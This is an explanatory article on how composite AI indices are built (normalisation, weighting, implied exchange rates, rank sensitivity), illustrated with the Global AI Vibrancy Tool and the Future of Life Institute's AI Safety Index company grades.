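# Composite AI indicators: why dimensions are tracked separately instead of summed

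## What is a composite AI indicator, and how is one built?

A composite AI indicator is a single number computed from several measures of artificial intelligence, usually as a weighted average. The measures might be test scores of AI models, grades for the safety practices of the companies that build them, or counts of a country's AI patents and supercomputers. Each measure is an *indicator*, a quantity that people can observe and use as evidence about something they cannot observe directly. For example, researchers give an AI system a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, and treat the score as a sign of its general capability.

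To predict where AI will be in two years, forecasters need an indicator with comparable readings from earlier years, and later a new reading to settle whether the prediction was right. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* recounts that the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, one of the first to call for an AI index, argued in 2017 that without measurement any judgement of AI progress risks being anecdotal or biased. A single benchmark rarely provides a long series of readings because of saturation: models improve until nearly all of them score close to the maximum, and the test no longer separates them. A scale that combines many benchmarks can stay useful for longer than any one of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives this as the purpose of its composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index, in its *Overview*.

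A *dashboard* shows several indicators side by side, while a *composite* combines them into one number. For example, three invented AI systems might each have a score out of 100 for capability (what the system can do) and another for safety (say, how reliably it refuses dangerous requests). System A scores 90 on capability and 30 on safety, B scores 60 on both, and C scores 30 and 90. A dashboard would show all six scores, while a composite that averages the two dimensions would give every system 60. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether to combine indicators. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) borrows names for the two camps: "aggregators", who think a single summary number can capture something real and also gets policymakers' attention, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at a good set of indicators because they find the choice of weights arbitrary.

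### What AI indices describe

Some AI indices rank models. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, computes each model's Intelligence Index score as a weighted average of nine evaluations, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Other indices grade companies, such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine developers. Others rank countries. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) ranks 36 countries using the Stanford University tool of the same name. A few publications try to cover the whole field. Stanford's annual AI Index has tracked subjects ranging from technical capabilities to public perception since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

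That last example has "index" in its name but no overall score, so by the definitions above it is closer to a dashboard. In general, the word "index" doesn't reliably indicate an overall score. Puerta Pereira reviewed nine AI indices, most of them about countries, and seven produce a total. The other two are the Stanford report and the AI Watch Index of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which analyses 22 indicators one by one. Some of the nine cover the development and adoption of AI, some cover its governance and its fit with human rights, and three cover both.

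### From a definition to a table of numbers

The standard manual for building composites is a 2008 handbook that statisticians at the OECD and the Joint Research Centre wrote mainly for people who rank countries. It sets out ten steps in an ideal order and applies them to the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations composite of eight indicators such as patents, internet diffusion and years of schooling.

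Building a composite indicator starts with a framework that defines what is to be measured and lists its parts. The OECD advises builders to start from what is desirable to measure, not from the data available, and to keep inputs separate from outputs. An index of innovation performance should count new products but leave out research spending, because spending is an input. By the same reasoning, an index of what AI models can do would leave out the computing power used to train them.

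The next step is to select the indicators. Builders consider relevance, soundness, timeliness and availability. The ideal data are often missing, so builders use a proxy instead. Fattorini and colleagues, for instance, use submissions to six academic conferences as a proxy for a country's activity in responsible AI. The selection also determines what the index covers. Artificial Analysis tests speech and multilingual performance separately, so its Intelligence Index mostly measures how well models work with English text.

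Almost every real table has missing values, and it matters why they are missing. A value may be missing by pure accident or for a reason that other columns explain. The problem is more serious when the absence depends on the missing value itself, as when high-income households decline to state their income. According to the OECD, no statistical test detects this, and most methods for filling gaps assume that it is not happening. It may be happening in AI data. Almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, while results on responsible-AI benchmarks remain sparse, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If developers tend to hold back results that would embarrass them, those gaps depend on the missing results themselves.

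A builder can drop cases with missing data, fill each gap with one estimate, or fill it with several plausible values to show the uncertainty. Current AI indices mostly use simple methods. Epoch AI drops any model with fewer than four benchmark scores, according to its *Included benchmarks*, and the Stanford team fills a country's missing value with the median of the other countries' values. A filled value can change the ranking. Suppose a fourth system, D, scores 80 on capability and its developer publishes no safety result. The builder fills the gap with 60, the median safety score of A, B and C. D then gets an overall score of 70 and leads the ranking, even though its safety score is only an estimate.

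Before combining indicators, the builder should also check how they correlate, because two that nearly always rise and fall together may count the same thing twice. Correlation alone can't settle whether they do. In a European index of how ready firms were for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet the OECD authors leave open whether these were one aspect of adoption or two.

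### Normalisation

Patents come in counts, schooling in years and benchmark results in percentages. If these were added without rescaling, the indicator with the largest numbers would dominate the total, so the builder first puts them on a common scale, a step called *normalisation*. An indicator on which low is good, such as a rate of harmful answers, also has to be reversed. Builders often use one of two methods to normalise.

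Min-max normalisation places each value between the worst and the best in the group:

$$z = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Here $x$ is the raw value, and $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest raw values among the systems or countries being compared. The worst performer gets 0 and the best gets 1. Many indices then multiply by 100.

The z-score measures distance from the average instead:

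$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the group's mean and $s$ its standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely values spread around the mean. An average performer gets 0, and a score of 1 means one standard deviation above average.

In the handbook's example, adults in Finland had an average of 10 years of schooling, in a group of 23 countries whose averages ranged from 7.1 to 12 years. Min-max converts Finland's 10 years to (10 − 7.1) / (12 − 7.1), or 0.59. The group's mean was about 9.6 years, and the z-score for the same 10 years is 0.26.

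The unit of measurement doesn't affect the results of either method. It can affect the results of a third method, which divides each value by that of the leading country. In an OECD example, a made-up index of temperature and humidity gives one country a slightly higher score in 2004 than in 2003 if temperatures are in Celsius, but a slightly lower one if they are in Fahrenheit.

Both methods depend on which other systems are in the group. Suppose system D, previously untested for safety, scores 0. The range of safety scores then widens from 30–90 to 0–90. After min-max normalisation to a 0–100 scale, A has 100 for capability and 33 for safety, B has 50 and 67, and C has 0 and 100. Their equal-weight averages are 67, 58 and 50. Without D, all three would have averaged 50, so adding D breaks the tie and puts A first, even though the original scores of A, B and C have not changed.

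One way to avoid this is to base the ends of the scale on the test itself. Epoch AI sets the score expected from random guessing to 0 and the highest achievable score to 1. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 0.60, regardless of who else takes the test. From here on, assume the scores of A, B and C are already normalised on a fixed scale like this, but from 0 to 100.

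### The weighted sum

What remains is to combine the normalised values. The OECD authors treat weighting and aggregation as one step, and by far the most common way to carry it out is

$$I = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

The composite $I$ is the sum of the normalised values, each multiplied by its weight. The subscript $i$ runs over the indicators, or over whole dimensions if the builder has already averaged the indicators inside each one. The value $z_i$ is indicator $i$ normalised by any method, not necessarily as a z-score. Its weight $w_i$ is between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1.

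The Intelligence Index, a current index from Artificial Analysis, gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories. For Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. The average of these scores is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. Small differences like this come from rounding and from one evaluation whose published score can change after Artificial Analysis has frozen the value it uses in the total.

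The sum often has several layers. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, averages indicators into ten dimensions, dimensions into three pillars and pillars into a country's total, with equal weights at every level. Other builders ask experts to divide a fixed number of points among the indicators, or derive weights from correlations in the data. For its indices of single professions, Artificial Analysis weights each capability by how often it appears in real tasks in that field (*Capability Indexes Methodology*).

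For the three invented systems the arithmetic fits in a small table. The weight on capability comes first in each pair.

| System | Capability | Safety | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Total, weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 66 | 54 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 90 | 60 | 54 | 66 |

With equal weights, the systems tie. Moving a tenth of the weight from safety to capability ranks them A, B, C, and swapping the two weights reverses that order. Each system's behavior is the same across all three columns of totals.

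### Testing the result and taking it apart

By this stage the builder has made several choices that could reasonably have been different, and the next step is to test how much they affect the results. Uncertainty analysis reruns the calculation many times with different indicators, normalisations, weights or ways of filling gaps in the data, and records how much the scores and ranks change. Sensitivity analysis then identifies which choice caused most of the change. With only two dimensions, one can work out the effect of the weights by hand. If $w$ is the weight on capability, A totals 30 + 60$w$, C totals 90 − 60$w$, and B totals 60 whatever $w$ is. So A leads when $w$ is above one half, C leads when it is below, and B never leads alone.

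Real rankings usually contain some positions that hold under different weighting methods and some that change. An OECD study ranked the 23 countries of the Technology Achievement Index under five such methods. Finland came first under all five. Norway came fifth under a method that gives each country the weights most favorable to it, and sixteenth under one that derives weights from experts' pairwise comparisons of the indicators. A reader who saw only one of these rankings could not tell that Finland's position was more secure than Norway's.

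The builder then goes back to the components to see what drives each total. In the same index, Finland and Japan have similar totals, 74 and 70, but very different component scores. Finland has 19 out of 100 for patents and 86 for internet diffusion, while Japan has 100 and 21. Anyone can make this comparison if the builder has documented the composite properly.

The last two of the ten steps are comparing the composite with outside measures and presenting the results. In the comparison, the builder checks whether the composite correlates with measures it should be related to. Among OECD countries, for example, differences in the Technology Achievement Index account for just under half of the variation in income per head (r² = 0.47), though this doesn't show whether technology raises income or higher income lets countries buy more technology. If income were one of the indicators, the builder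 would have to remove it before making the comparison. The simplest way to present the results is a table of totals in rank order. A bar chart that splits each country's total into its weighted components takes little more space and lets readers see the components.

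## What does a weight commit its author to?

The weights in a weighted sum fix how much of one dimension makes up for a loss in another. This is the composite's *implied exchange rate*, and anyone who publishes a set of weights is committed to one, even if they have never worked it out. People tend to read weights more loosely, as degrees of importance. In the example of systems A, B and C, raising the weight on capability from 0.5 to 0.6 put A first. That may look like a decision that capability matters somewhat more than safety, but it also reduced how much extra capability is needed to make up for a given loss in safety.

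### From the formula to the rate

With two dimensions, capability ($c$) and safety ($s$), the total changes by

$$\Delta I = w_c\,\Delta z_c + w_s\,\Delta z_s$$

where $\Delta$ means "change in". The total stays the same when the two terms cancel. So a loss of one normalised point of capability requires a gain of $w_c / w_s$ normalised points of safety. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 that is 1.5 points. System A could fall from 90 to 80 on capability, rise from 30 to 45 on safety, and keep its total of 66.

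This rate is in normalised units, and few people have opinions about those. To express it in the original scores one has to undo the normalisation. Min-max scaling divides every change by the range $r = x_{\max} - x_{\min}$, so the number of original safety points that make up for one lost capability point is

$$E = \frac{w_c / r_c}{w_s / r_s} = \frac{w_c}{w_s} \times \frac{r_s}{r_c}$$

For z-scores the formula is the same, with standard deviations in place of ranges.

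Under min-max scaling, how many points on one dimension offset a point on another depends on both the weights and the spread of the group's scores. The index's author doesn't choose that spread and may never have looked at it. If capability scores span 20 points and safety scores span 40, equal weights make one capability point worth two safety points. For the points to trade one for one, the weights would have to be 1/3 for capability and 2/3 for safety. Each weight is the value of moving from the worst score in the group to the best, so nobody can choose it sensibly without knowing those two scores.

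### How a newcomer can reverse a ranking

Adding a system to the group can do more than break a tie. As an example, we can score four more invented systems, P, Q, R and S, with min-max scaling and equal weights, then add a fifth, T.

| System | Capability | Safety | Total without T | Total with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 50 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Q | 70 | 65 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 |
| R | 60 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
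| S | 65 | 40 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| T | 100 | 60 | – | 0.75 |

P leads Q by 0.625 to 0.5625 without T. Adding T to the group puts Q ahead of P by 0.4375 to 0.375, although neither system has changed. It also moves R from behind both to ahead of both.

The ranking of P and Q reverses because adding T changes the exchange rate between capability and safety points, even though both weights stay at 0.5. P has 10 more capability points than Q and 15 fewer safety points. Before T is added, capability scores run from 60 to 80 and safety scores from 40 to 80, so a capability point is worth two safety points. P's capability lead is then worth 20 safety points, more than its 15-point safety deficit. T extends the capability range to 60–100 and leaves the safety range unchanged, so a capability point is now worth one safety point. P's lead is then worth only 10 safety points, less than its deficit.

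AI models are especially prone to this because new releases keep raising the top of the capability range. Fixed endpoints, like those Epoch AI uses, prevent it unless someone changes them.

### Ravallion's argument

The dispute over the unstated trade-offs in composite weights predates AI indices, and much of it concerns the Human Development Index (HDI), a United Nations composite of life expectancy, schooling and income per head. The World Bank economist Martin Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, calls a composite a "mashup index" if its designer is free to choose both the components and the weights, limited only by the available data. He points out that gross domestic product also adds up unlike things, but its weights are market prices, and economists have a theory of when prices are defensible weights and how to correct them when they aren't. The weights in a mashup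 index have no comparable basis. Most composites that mix different dimensions of AI would also count as mashups, since there is no market in which people trade coding ability against refusals of dangerous requests.

Ravallion's main complaint is that designers state the weights on their rescaled components but almost never what those weights imply for the underlying quantities. He calculated that in the 2010 edition of the HDI, an extra year of life expectancy was worth about $0.50 of income per head in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. One reason is that the index uses the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar adds more to a poor country's score and a year of life is worth fewer dollars there. A new formula, which multiplied the components instead of adding them, also reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries. Under this formula, Zimbabwe's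 score would fall if the country gained a year of life expectancy at a cost of more than 51 cents per person. Ravallion doubts that anyone at the United Nations intended this.

Another of his examples is the Multidimensional Poverty Index, which gives a third of its weight each to health, education and living standards. Health has two components, one of them child mortality, so each gets a sixth. Living standards have six, so each gets an eighteenth, and three of them together get a sixth. The death of a child therefore counts the same as the combination of a dirt floor, cooking with wood, and lacking basic possessions such as a radio, telephone or bicycle. Few people would accept that comparison, although the equal thirds behind it look harmless.

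Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi, from the team behind the 2010 HDI, objected that their index was never a complete measure of welfare, so its trade-offs don't express anyone's values. Ravallion answered that he was only describing the valuation built into the index. If readers use it as a yardstick of well-being, they need to know its trade-offs, and may then conclude that it is a poor yardstick. This seems right, and it applies equally to an AI index whose publisher calls it only a rough guide, because the trade-offs still affect the ranking.

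Ravallion also asks what the total adds to a dashboard of its components. Suppose a government can give each district either cash transfers or better public services. Some districts have low incomes and decent services, while others have the opposite problem. A combined poverty score can't show which district needs which, so the government would have to look at the components anyway to avoid sending services to places that already have them. Ravallion still doesn't want to abandon mashup indices. He accepts that averaging several noisy indicators can reduce measurement error, and that the HDI drew attention to aspects of welfare that income misses. He wants designers to declare the trade-offs and test how far the rankings depend on them.

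### Nominal weight and actual influence

An author who accepts the exchange rate may still be surprised by which indicators determine the ranking. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) measure an indicator's influence as the share of the variation in the total that would disappear, on average, if that indicator were fixed. When the relationship between the indicator and the total is linear, this share is their squared correlation.

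They imagine a dean who rates professors on publications, teaching and administrative work, giving each a third of the weight. In the first case, the three are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1. Publications then account for 7/9 of the variation in the total, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each, so the ranking mostly reflects publications despite the equal weights. (The paper gives 1/63 each for teaching and administration. That must be a slip, because by its own formula the shares of uncorrelated indicators add up to 1.)

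The dean could convert all three scores to z-scores, which would give them the same variance. But suppose that teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. Teaching and administration would then each have an influence of 0.66, against 0.23 for publications. These figures sum to more than 1 because teaching and administration share much of their variation. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

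In this case, weights of about 46% for publications and 27% for each of the others would make all three equally influential. Often, though, changing the weights can't fix the problem. If two indicators have a correlation of 0.9, a total made entirely of the first still has a correlation of 0.9 with the second, so the second has an influence of 0.81 with a weight of zero. A designer who wanted it to have half the influence of the first would have to give it a negative weight. Paruolo and colleagues examined six composites, including two editions of the HDI and two university league tables. Nominal weights hardly ever matched actual influence, and in most instances no set of non-negative weights could have given the indicators the importance their designers had declared.

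A test's influence on a ranking is different from the rate at which its points trade against another test's, and correcting one can distort the other. Suppose leading AI models all score between 95 and 97 on a refusal test and between 30 and 70 on a coding test, both on fixed scales from 0 to 100. In an equally weighted average, a point on one test offsets a point on the other, but refusal scores can shift the total by at most 1 point and coding scores by up to 20, so the ranking depends almost entirely on coding. Min-max scaling would give the two tests the same range, but it would also make one refusal point worth 20 coding points, so a tiny fluctuation in refusal scores could reorder the models.

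### How far rankings depend on the weights

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. In the group of four without T, P beats S on both dimensions, so it ranks higher under any positive weights. R beats S unless capability has more than 80% of the weight, and P beats Q only if capability has more than 3/7 of it, or about 43%. If everyone involved agreed that capability should have between 40% and 60% of the weight, R would rank above S throughout that range, but Q would rank above P near the lower end. Checking the two ends of the range is enough to tell whether a lead holds throughout, because the gap between two totals changes linearly with the weight.

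Foster, McGillivray and Seth found in *Rank robustness of composite indices* (2009) that the HDI, like the Technology Achievement Index, has some rankings that hold when the weights change and others that don't. Seth and McGillivray then tested changes over time in *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness* (2016). They assumed that people can agree on a minimum and a maximum weight for each component, and checked whether a comparison holds for all weights within those limits. Fewer than a third of the improvements that the HDI recorded for countries between 1980 and 2013 passed this test. A rise in a composite score is therefore much weaker evidence of progress than it looks, which matters to anyone who wants to forecast such a score.

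A reweighted index can correlate closely with the original and still lead to very different decisions, so the high correlations that designers often cite are a weak defense of their weights. Ravallion shows this with an index of policy quality that the World Bank uses, in part, to divide cheap loans among poor countries. The index gives extra weight to governance, and its correlation with an equally weighted version is 0.96. But the loan formula is very sensitive to the score, and he estimates that switching from equal weights to the governance-heavy ones multiplies a country's allocation by anywhere from 0.68 to 2.49. The change is 20% or more for 31 of the 77 countries.

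### The Global AI Vibrancy Tool

Stanford's ranking of countries by AI activity is a useful example because Stanford publishes the default weights and lets users change them. The current edition, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), uses data up to 2024, and Stanford HAI plans another update by the end of 2026. The United States ranks first with 78.6 points out of 100, followed by China with 36.95 and India with 21.59, according to Business Standard's *India placed third in global AI vibrancy index after US, China* (2026).

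According to the 2024 paper, four senior members of the AI Index team each gave every indicator and every pillar (a group of related indicators) between 0 and 10 points, and the tool uses the medians as weights. Research and development got 10, the economy 8, infrastructure 6, policy and governance 4, and diversity 1. Responsible AI, education and public opinion got 2 each. On pillar scores, a country therefore needs five extra points in responsible AI to make up for one lost point in research and development.

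These weights reflect data quality as well as importance. The four experts considered responsible AI and education relatively important, but Fattorini and colleagues report that the team lowered both weights because too few countries had good data. This is a reasonable precaution, but a reader can't tell from the 2 whether the experts thought responsible AI was unimportant or just badly measured, and the exchange rate is five to one in either case.

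The default weights published for the 2024 edition allow a calculation like Ravallion's. Policy and governance has 4 of the 35 pillar points, and having a national AI strategy has 10 of the 26 indicator points inside it. A country that adopts its first strategy therefore gains 4.4 points on the overall index, provided that some other country still lacks one. Those 4.4 points would have covered nearly the whole gap between the United Arab Emirates, fifth with 22.72 points, and Singapore, tenth with 18.15. Total private investment in AI contributes at most 3.6 points, which is the difference between the country with the least investment and the United States, which had $67.2 billion in 2023. Adopting a first strategy thus directly adds more to a country's score than $67 billion of private investment.

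Users can move sliders for every pillar and indicator, which is close to what Ravallion recommended for mashup indices. How much the sliders matter depends on where a country stands. The United States came first in all three of the 2024 edition's sub-indices, for innovation, economic competitiveness, and policy and public engagement, so no weighting of those three would displace it. Lower ranks depend much more on the weights. Luxembourg came third for economic competitiveness and Belgium third for policy, but neither made the overall top ten. For the current edition, Infobae's *Cuáles son los 36 países que están liderando el desarrollo* (2026) lists the United Kingdom fifth with 16.64 points and Brazil sixteenth with 12.74, a gap of 3.9 points across eleven places. Fattorini and colleagues themselves warn that slight changes in weights can significantly alter ranks in the middle and lower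 tiers.

France ranked sixth in the 2024 edition and ranks thirteenth in the current one. The team added a year of data and also revised the set of indicators, so the two ranks alone don't show how much France's position really changed.

The sliders run from "lowest importance" to "highest importance". Moving one changes dozens of exchange rates between dollars, patents, laws and supercomputers, but the user doesn't see any of them. A more informative control would let the user enter these rates directly, for example how many patents should count the same as one notable AI model, and would calculate the weights from them.

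### Can anyone supply neutral weights?

Equal weights are not necessarily neutral, though they are often defended on the grounds that a designer with no reason to favor one dimension should favor none. In a single example, equal weights gave P and Q two different exchange rates, and at most one of those rates can be neutral. Equal weights do have the merits that they are easy to explain and that a designer can't have tuned them to produce a preferred winner.

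The effect of equal weights depends on how the designer groups the indicators. The 2024 Vibrancy Tool has 42 indicators, of which 13 concern research and development and one concerns diversity. Weighting the indicators equally would give research 31% of the total and diversity 2.4%, while weighting the eight pillars equally would give each pillar 12.5%. When indicators are weighted equally, a designer can also raise a dimension's weight by splitting one of its tests into two, without changing any stated weight. Equal weighting is harmless when the components rise and fall together so closely that any weights give almost the same ranking, but then a single component would give much the same ranking too.

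Some indexes get their weights from experts. The Vibrancy Tool's team had experts hand out points, a practice Paruolo and colleagues call a vivid example of people treating weights as measures of importance. The experts judge how important each dimension is, but the formula uses their points as exchange rates between dimensions. It would be better to ask a panel how large a gain in coding ability, if any, would make up for a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2%, because the answer would at least be an exchange rate. Leaving the weighting to each reviewer, as the Future of Life Institute does for its company grades, only makes the exchange rate harder to find.

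Specialists may know better than others what a one-point rise in harmful answers would lead to, but they have no special authority over how much harm is acceptable in return for a more useful system, because that is a value judgment. Ravallion quotes the economists Marlier and Atkinson, who warn that choosing a composite may conceal the fact that it resolves "what is at heart a political problem."

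The remaining option is to derive the weights from the data. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the weights that make the total vary as much as possible across the group. Related methods give more weight to indicators that agree with the others. This makes sense if all the indicators are imperfect measures of one underlying thing, because agreement is then a sign of accuracy. If they measure different things, the same procedure gives an indicator less weight for measuring something the others don't. For example, if nine coding tests agreed with one another and one safety test was unrelated to them, the safety test would get almost no weight, regardless of how much it mattered to the people who use these systems.

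Data can give better weights when there is an outcome to predict. Ravallion suggests that if an index of business regulation is meant to identify rules that hold back growth, a regression of growth on the separate components can show how much each one matters. He adds that the index is then unnecessary, because the regression has found the right weights for that purpose and another purpose would need different ones. A forecaster could use capability and safety scores in the same way to predict company spending on AI models. The weights would show how buyers respond to capability and safety, but not how much safety anyone ought to give up for capability.

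Where people have to choose the weights, Ravallion would accept a first set as a starting point, to be revised after public debate about the trade-offs. The Human Development Index's designers gave health, education and income a third each in 1990, and those weights were still in place after twenty years of argument.

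## What does a total hide?

Even if everyone accepted the weights, a composite would still lose information, because movements in opposite directions cancel out. If the weighted rises equal the weighted falls, the total stays the same, however large the changes are. Suppose system B scores 60 for capability and 60 for safety, then 75 and 45 after one update, and 90 and 30 after the next. Its equal-weight total is 60 each time, even though its safety score has halved. Each extra dimension adds another independent way for the scores to change without affecting the total, so with six dimensions there are five.

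Cancellation takes three forms, and each needs a different check. An uneven profile exists at a single date, when high scores make up for low ones, so one look at the components is enough to find it. Opposite trends develop over time, so finding them requires the components from two dates. Third, the builder can change what goes into the total. If B's original safety score of 60 was the average of 40 on a refusal test and 80 on an honesty test, dropping the honesty test would lower B's total from 60 to 50 with no change in its behavior. Such a change can also offset a real one, leaving the total unchanged.

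A builder can separate the two effects by scoring the later date both ways:

$$I'_2 - I_1 = (I_2 - I_1) + (I'_2 - I_2)$$

Here $I_1$ is the earlier total, $I_2$ is the later total with the old indicators, and $I'_2$ is the later total with the new ones. The first bracket is the change in the systems, and the second is the effect of switching indicators.

### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

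All three forms appear in the company grades of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment, or how well a company tests its current models for dangerous capabilities
- current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, safeguards, privacy, incidents and military use
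- safety frameworks, the published rules for managing risk
- existential safety, or how prepared the company is to control future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing, which includes the company's stance on regulation

The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade per domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The experts had no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on, with 0.3 or 0.4 between neighboring grades), averaged them within each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

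Because the six domains have equal weights, gaining a full letter grade in information sharing makes up for losing one in existential safety. The published letter grades are rounded down, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C rather than a C+, which starts at 2.3.

### A C+ with a D+ inside it

Anthropic has come first in the last three editions, with almost the same score each time. The last column of the table shows the difference between the two most recent editions, with letter grades converted to grade points.

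| Anthropic | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | B | C+ | −0.7 |
| Current harms | B- | C+ | B- | +0.4 |
| Safety frameworks | C | C+ | B- | +0.4 |
| Existential safety | D | D | D+ | +0.3 |
| Governance and accountability | A- | B- | B | +0.3 |
| Information sharing | A- | A- | B+ | −0.4 |
| Overall grade | C+ | C+ | C+ | none |
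| Overall score | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |

In summer 2026 Anthropic's domain grades ranged from B+ for information sharing to D+ for existential safety. Its overall C+ barely depends on that D+. A zero in existential safety would have lowered that domain's score by at most 1.7 points and the average of the six domains by at most 0.28, leaving a total of about 2.38, which is still a C+. Some other formulas would penalise a weak domain more heavily, but in a plain average the other five domains can make up for it.

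Anthropic and OpenAI both have a D+ in existential safety, but OpenAI's total is 0.38 lower. The gap comes mostly from other domains, especially governance, where Anthropic has a B and OpenAI a C. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic leads every domain except risk assessment, but its lead in existential safety must be less than 0.4 points because both scores fall within the D+ band. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and ranked them above the rest for their research and their support of outside researchers. Someone who cared mainly about control of future systems would therefore learn little from the difference between 2.66 and 2.28.

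### Opposite trends

Anthropic's total fell by 0.01 between the last two editions. Judging by the letter grades, four domains rose by a combined 1.4 points and two fell by a combined 1.1. These figures are rough because letter grades round the scores, and a one-step move, such as A- to B+, could reflect a very small change in the underlying score. The fall in risk assessment is more certain, because going from a B to a C+ takes a drop of more than 0.3 points. Since the total barely changed, the other five domains together must have gained nearly as much as risk assessment lost.

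The same pattern appeared in the previous interval, in different domains. From summer to winter 2025, Anthropic's governance grade fell from A- to B- while its risk assessment grade rose from C+ to B, and its total rose by 0.03.

The other companies' grades show what else the totals conceal. Each cell gives the winter 2025 grade and then the summer 2026 grade.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Score |
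|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | B → C+ | C- → C | C+ → C+ | D → D+ | C+ → C | B → B- | 2.31 → 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ → C+ | C → C | C+ → C | D → D | C- → C- | C → B- | 2.08 → 2.01 |
| Meta | D → D+ | D+ → D- | D+ → C- | F → F | D → D+ | D- → D+ | 1.10 → 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D+ → F | D → C- | D- → D- | F → F | D → F | C- → D | 1.12 → 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D → F | D+ → C- | F → D- | F → F | D+ → D- | D+ → D | 0.98 → 0.87 |
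| xAI | D → D- | F → F | D+ → D | F → F | D → F | C → D | 1.17 → 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D → F | D+ → D- | F → F | F → F | D → F | C- → D- | 1.02 → 0.47 |
| Mistral | new: F | new: F | new: F | new: F | new: F | new: D- | new: 0.33 |

A rising total can hide a decline in one domain, just as a flat total can. Meta's total rose by 0.22, the largest gain of any company, and Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth. But its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D- over the same period. Reviewers cited its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding.

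Each domain grade is itself a composite, weighted implicitly by the reviewers' judgment, so gains and losses also cancel within domains. One reviewer wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic's retreat on its safety framework had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The company had replaced a commitment to pause development unilaterally with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. Yet its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. The reviewers also judged its framework the most detailed in the industry, with defined thresholds, risk tiers and outside reviews, which presumably outweighed the weaker commitment. Meta's frameworks grade also rose, although it too had backslid on its pause commitments.

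### When the contents change

The Future of Life Institute keeps the indicators in its index largely stable so that readers can follow each company over time, but their number rose from 33 in summer 2025 to 35 in winter 2025 and 37 in summer 2026.

For the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute replaced two tests of how well models withstand attacks with a set of safety tests from the Center for AI Safety, because nobody could repeat the old tests on the newest models. It also gave the information sharing domain three new indicators on voluntary commitments and moved the indicator on lobbying and regulation there from the governance domain.

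Taking lobbying out of the governance domain may explain part of Anthropic's fall from A- to B- there, since reviewers considered the company relatively supportive of AI safety laws. OpenAI (C- to C+) and Google DeepMind (D to C-), which the institute urged to lobby less against such laws, both rose in governance in the same edition, as one would expect from the change. There were also other reasons for them to rise. Google DeepMind had shared details of its whistleblower policy, for example, and reviewers preferred OpenAI's new corporate structure to a purely for-profit one.

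In summer 2026 the institute added serious incidents and military use to the current harms domain, which went from seven indicators to nine. Anthropic's grade in the domain rose anyway, but nobody can calculate what it would have been under the old list, because the reviewers grade the domain as a whole and don't score each indicator. To measure the effect of the new indicators, they would have to grade the domain twice, once with those indicators and once without.

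The Future of Life Institute's review panel changed as well. It had six reviewers in summer 2025, and two more joined for the winter edition. By summer 2026, two of the original six had left and one new reviewer had joined. The winter edition required at least three reviewers per domain. If one of three reviewers is replaced by someone who grades a full letter lower, the domain score drops by 0.33 and the overall score by almost 0.06. Anthropic's total moved by less than that, first by 0.03 and then by 0.01, so we can't tell from either change whether the company became safer.

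Even the fall in risk assessment is hard to interpret. The six indicators in that domain kept the same titles, but of the eight companies present in both editions, six received lower grades, Google DeepMind held steady and Meta rose. Either weaker testing across the industry or stricter grading would produce this pattern. The reviewers said the leading companies had maintained their evaluation processes, which fits stricter grading somewhat better. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't compare the grades given by reviewers who served on both panels.

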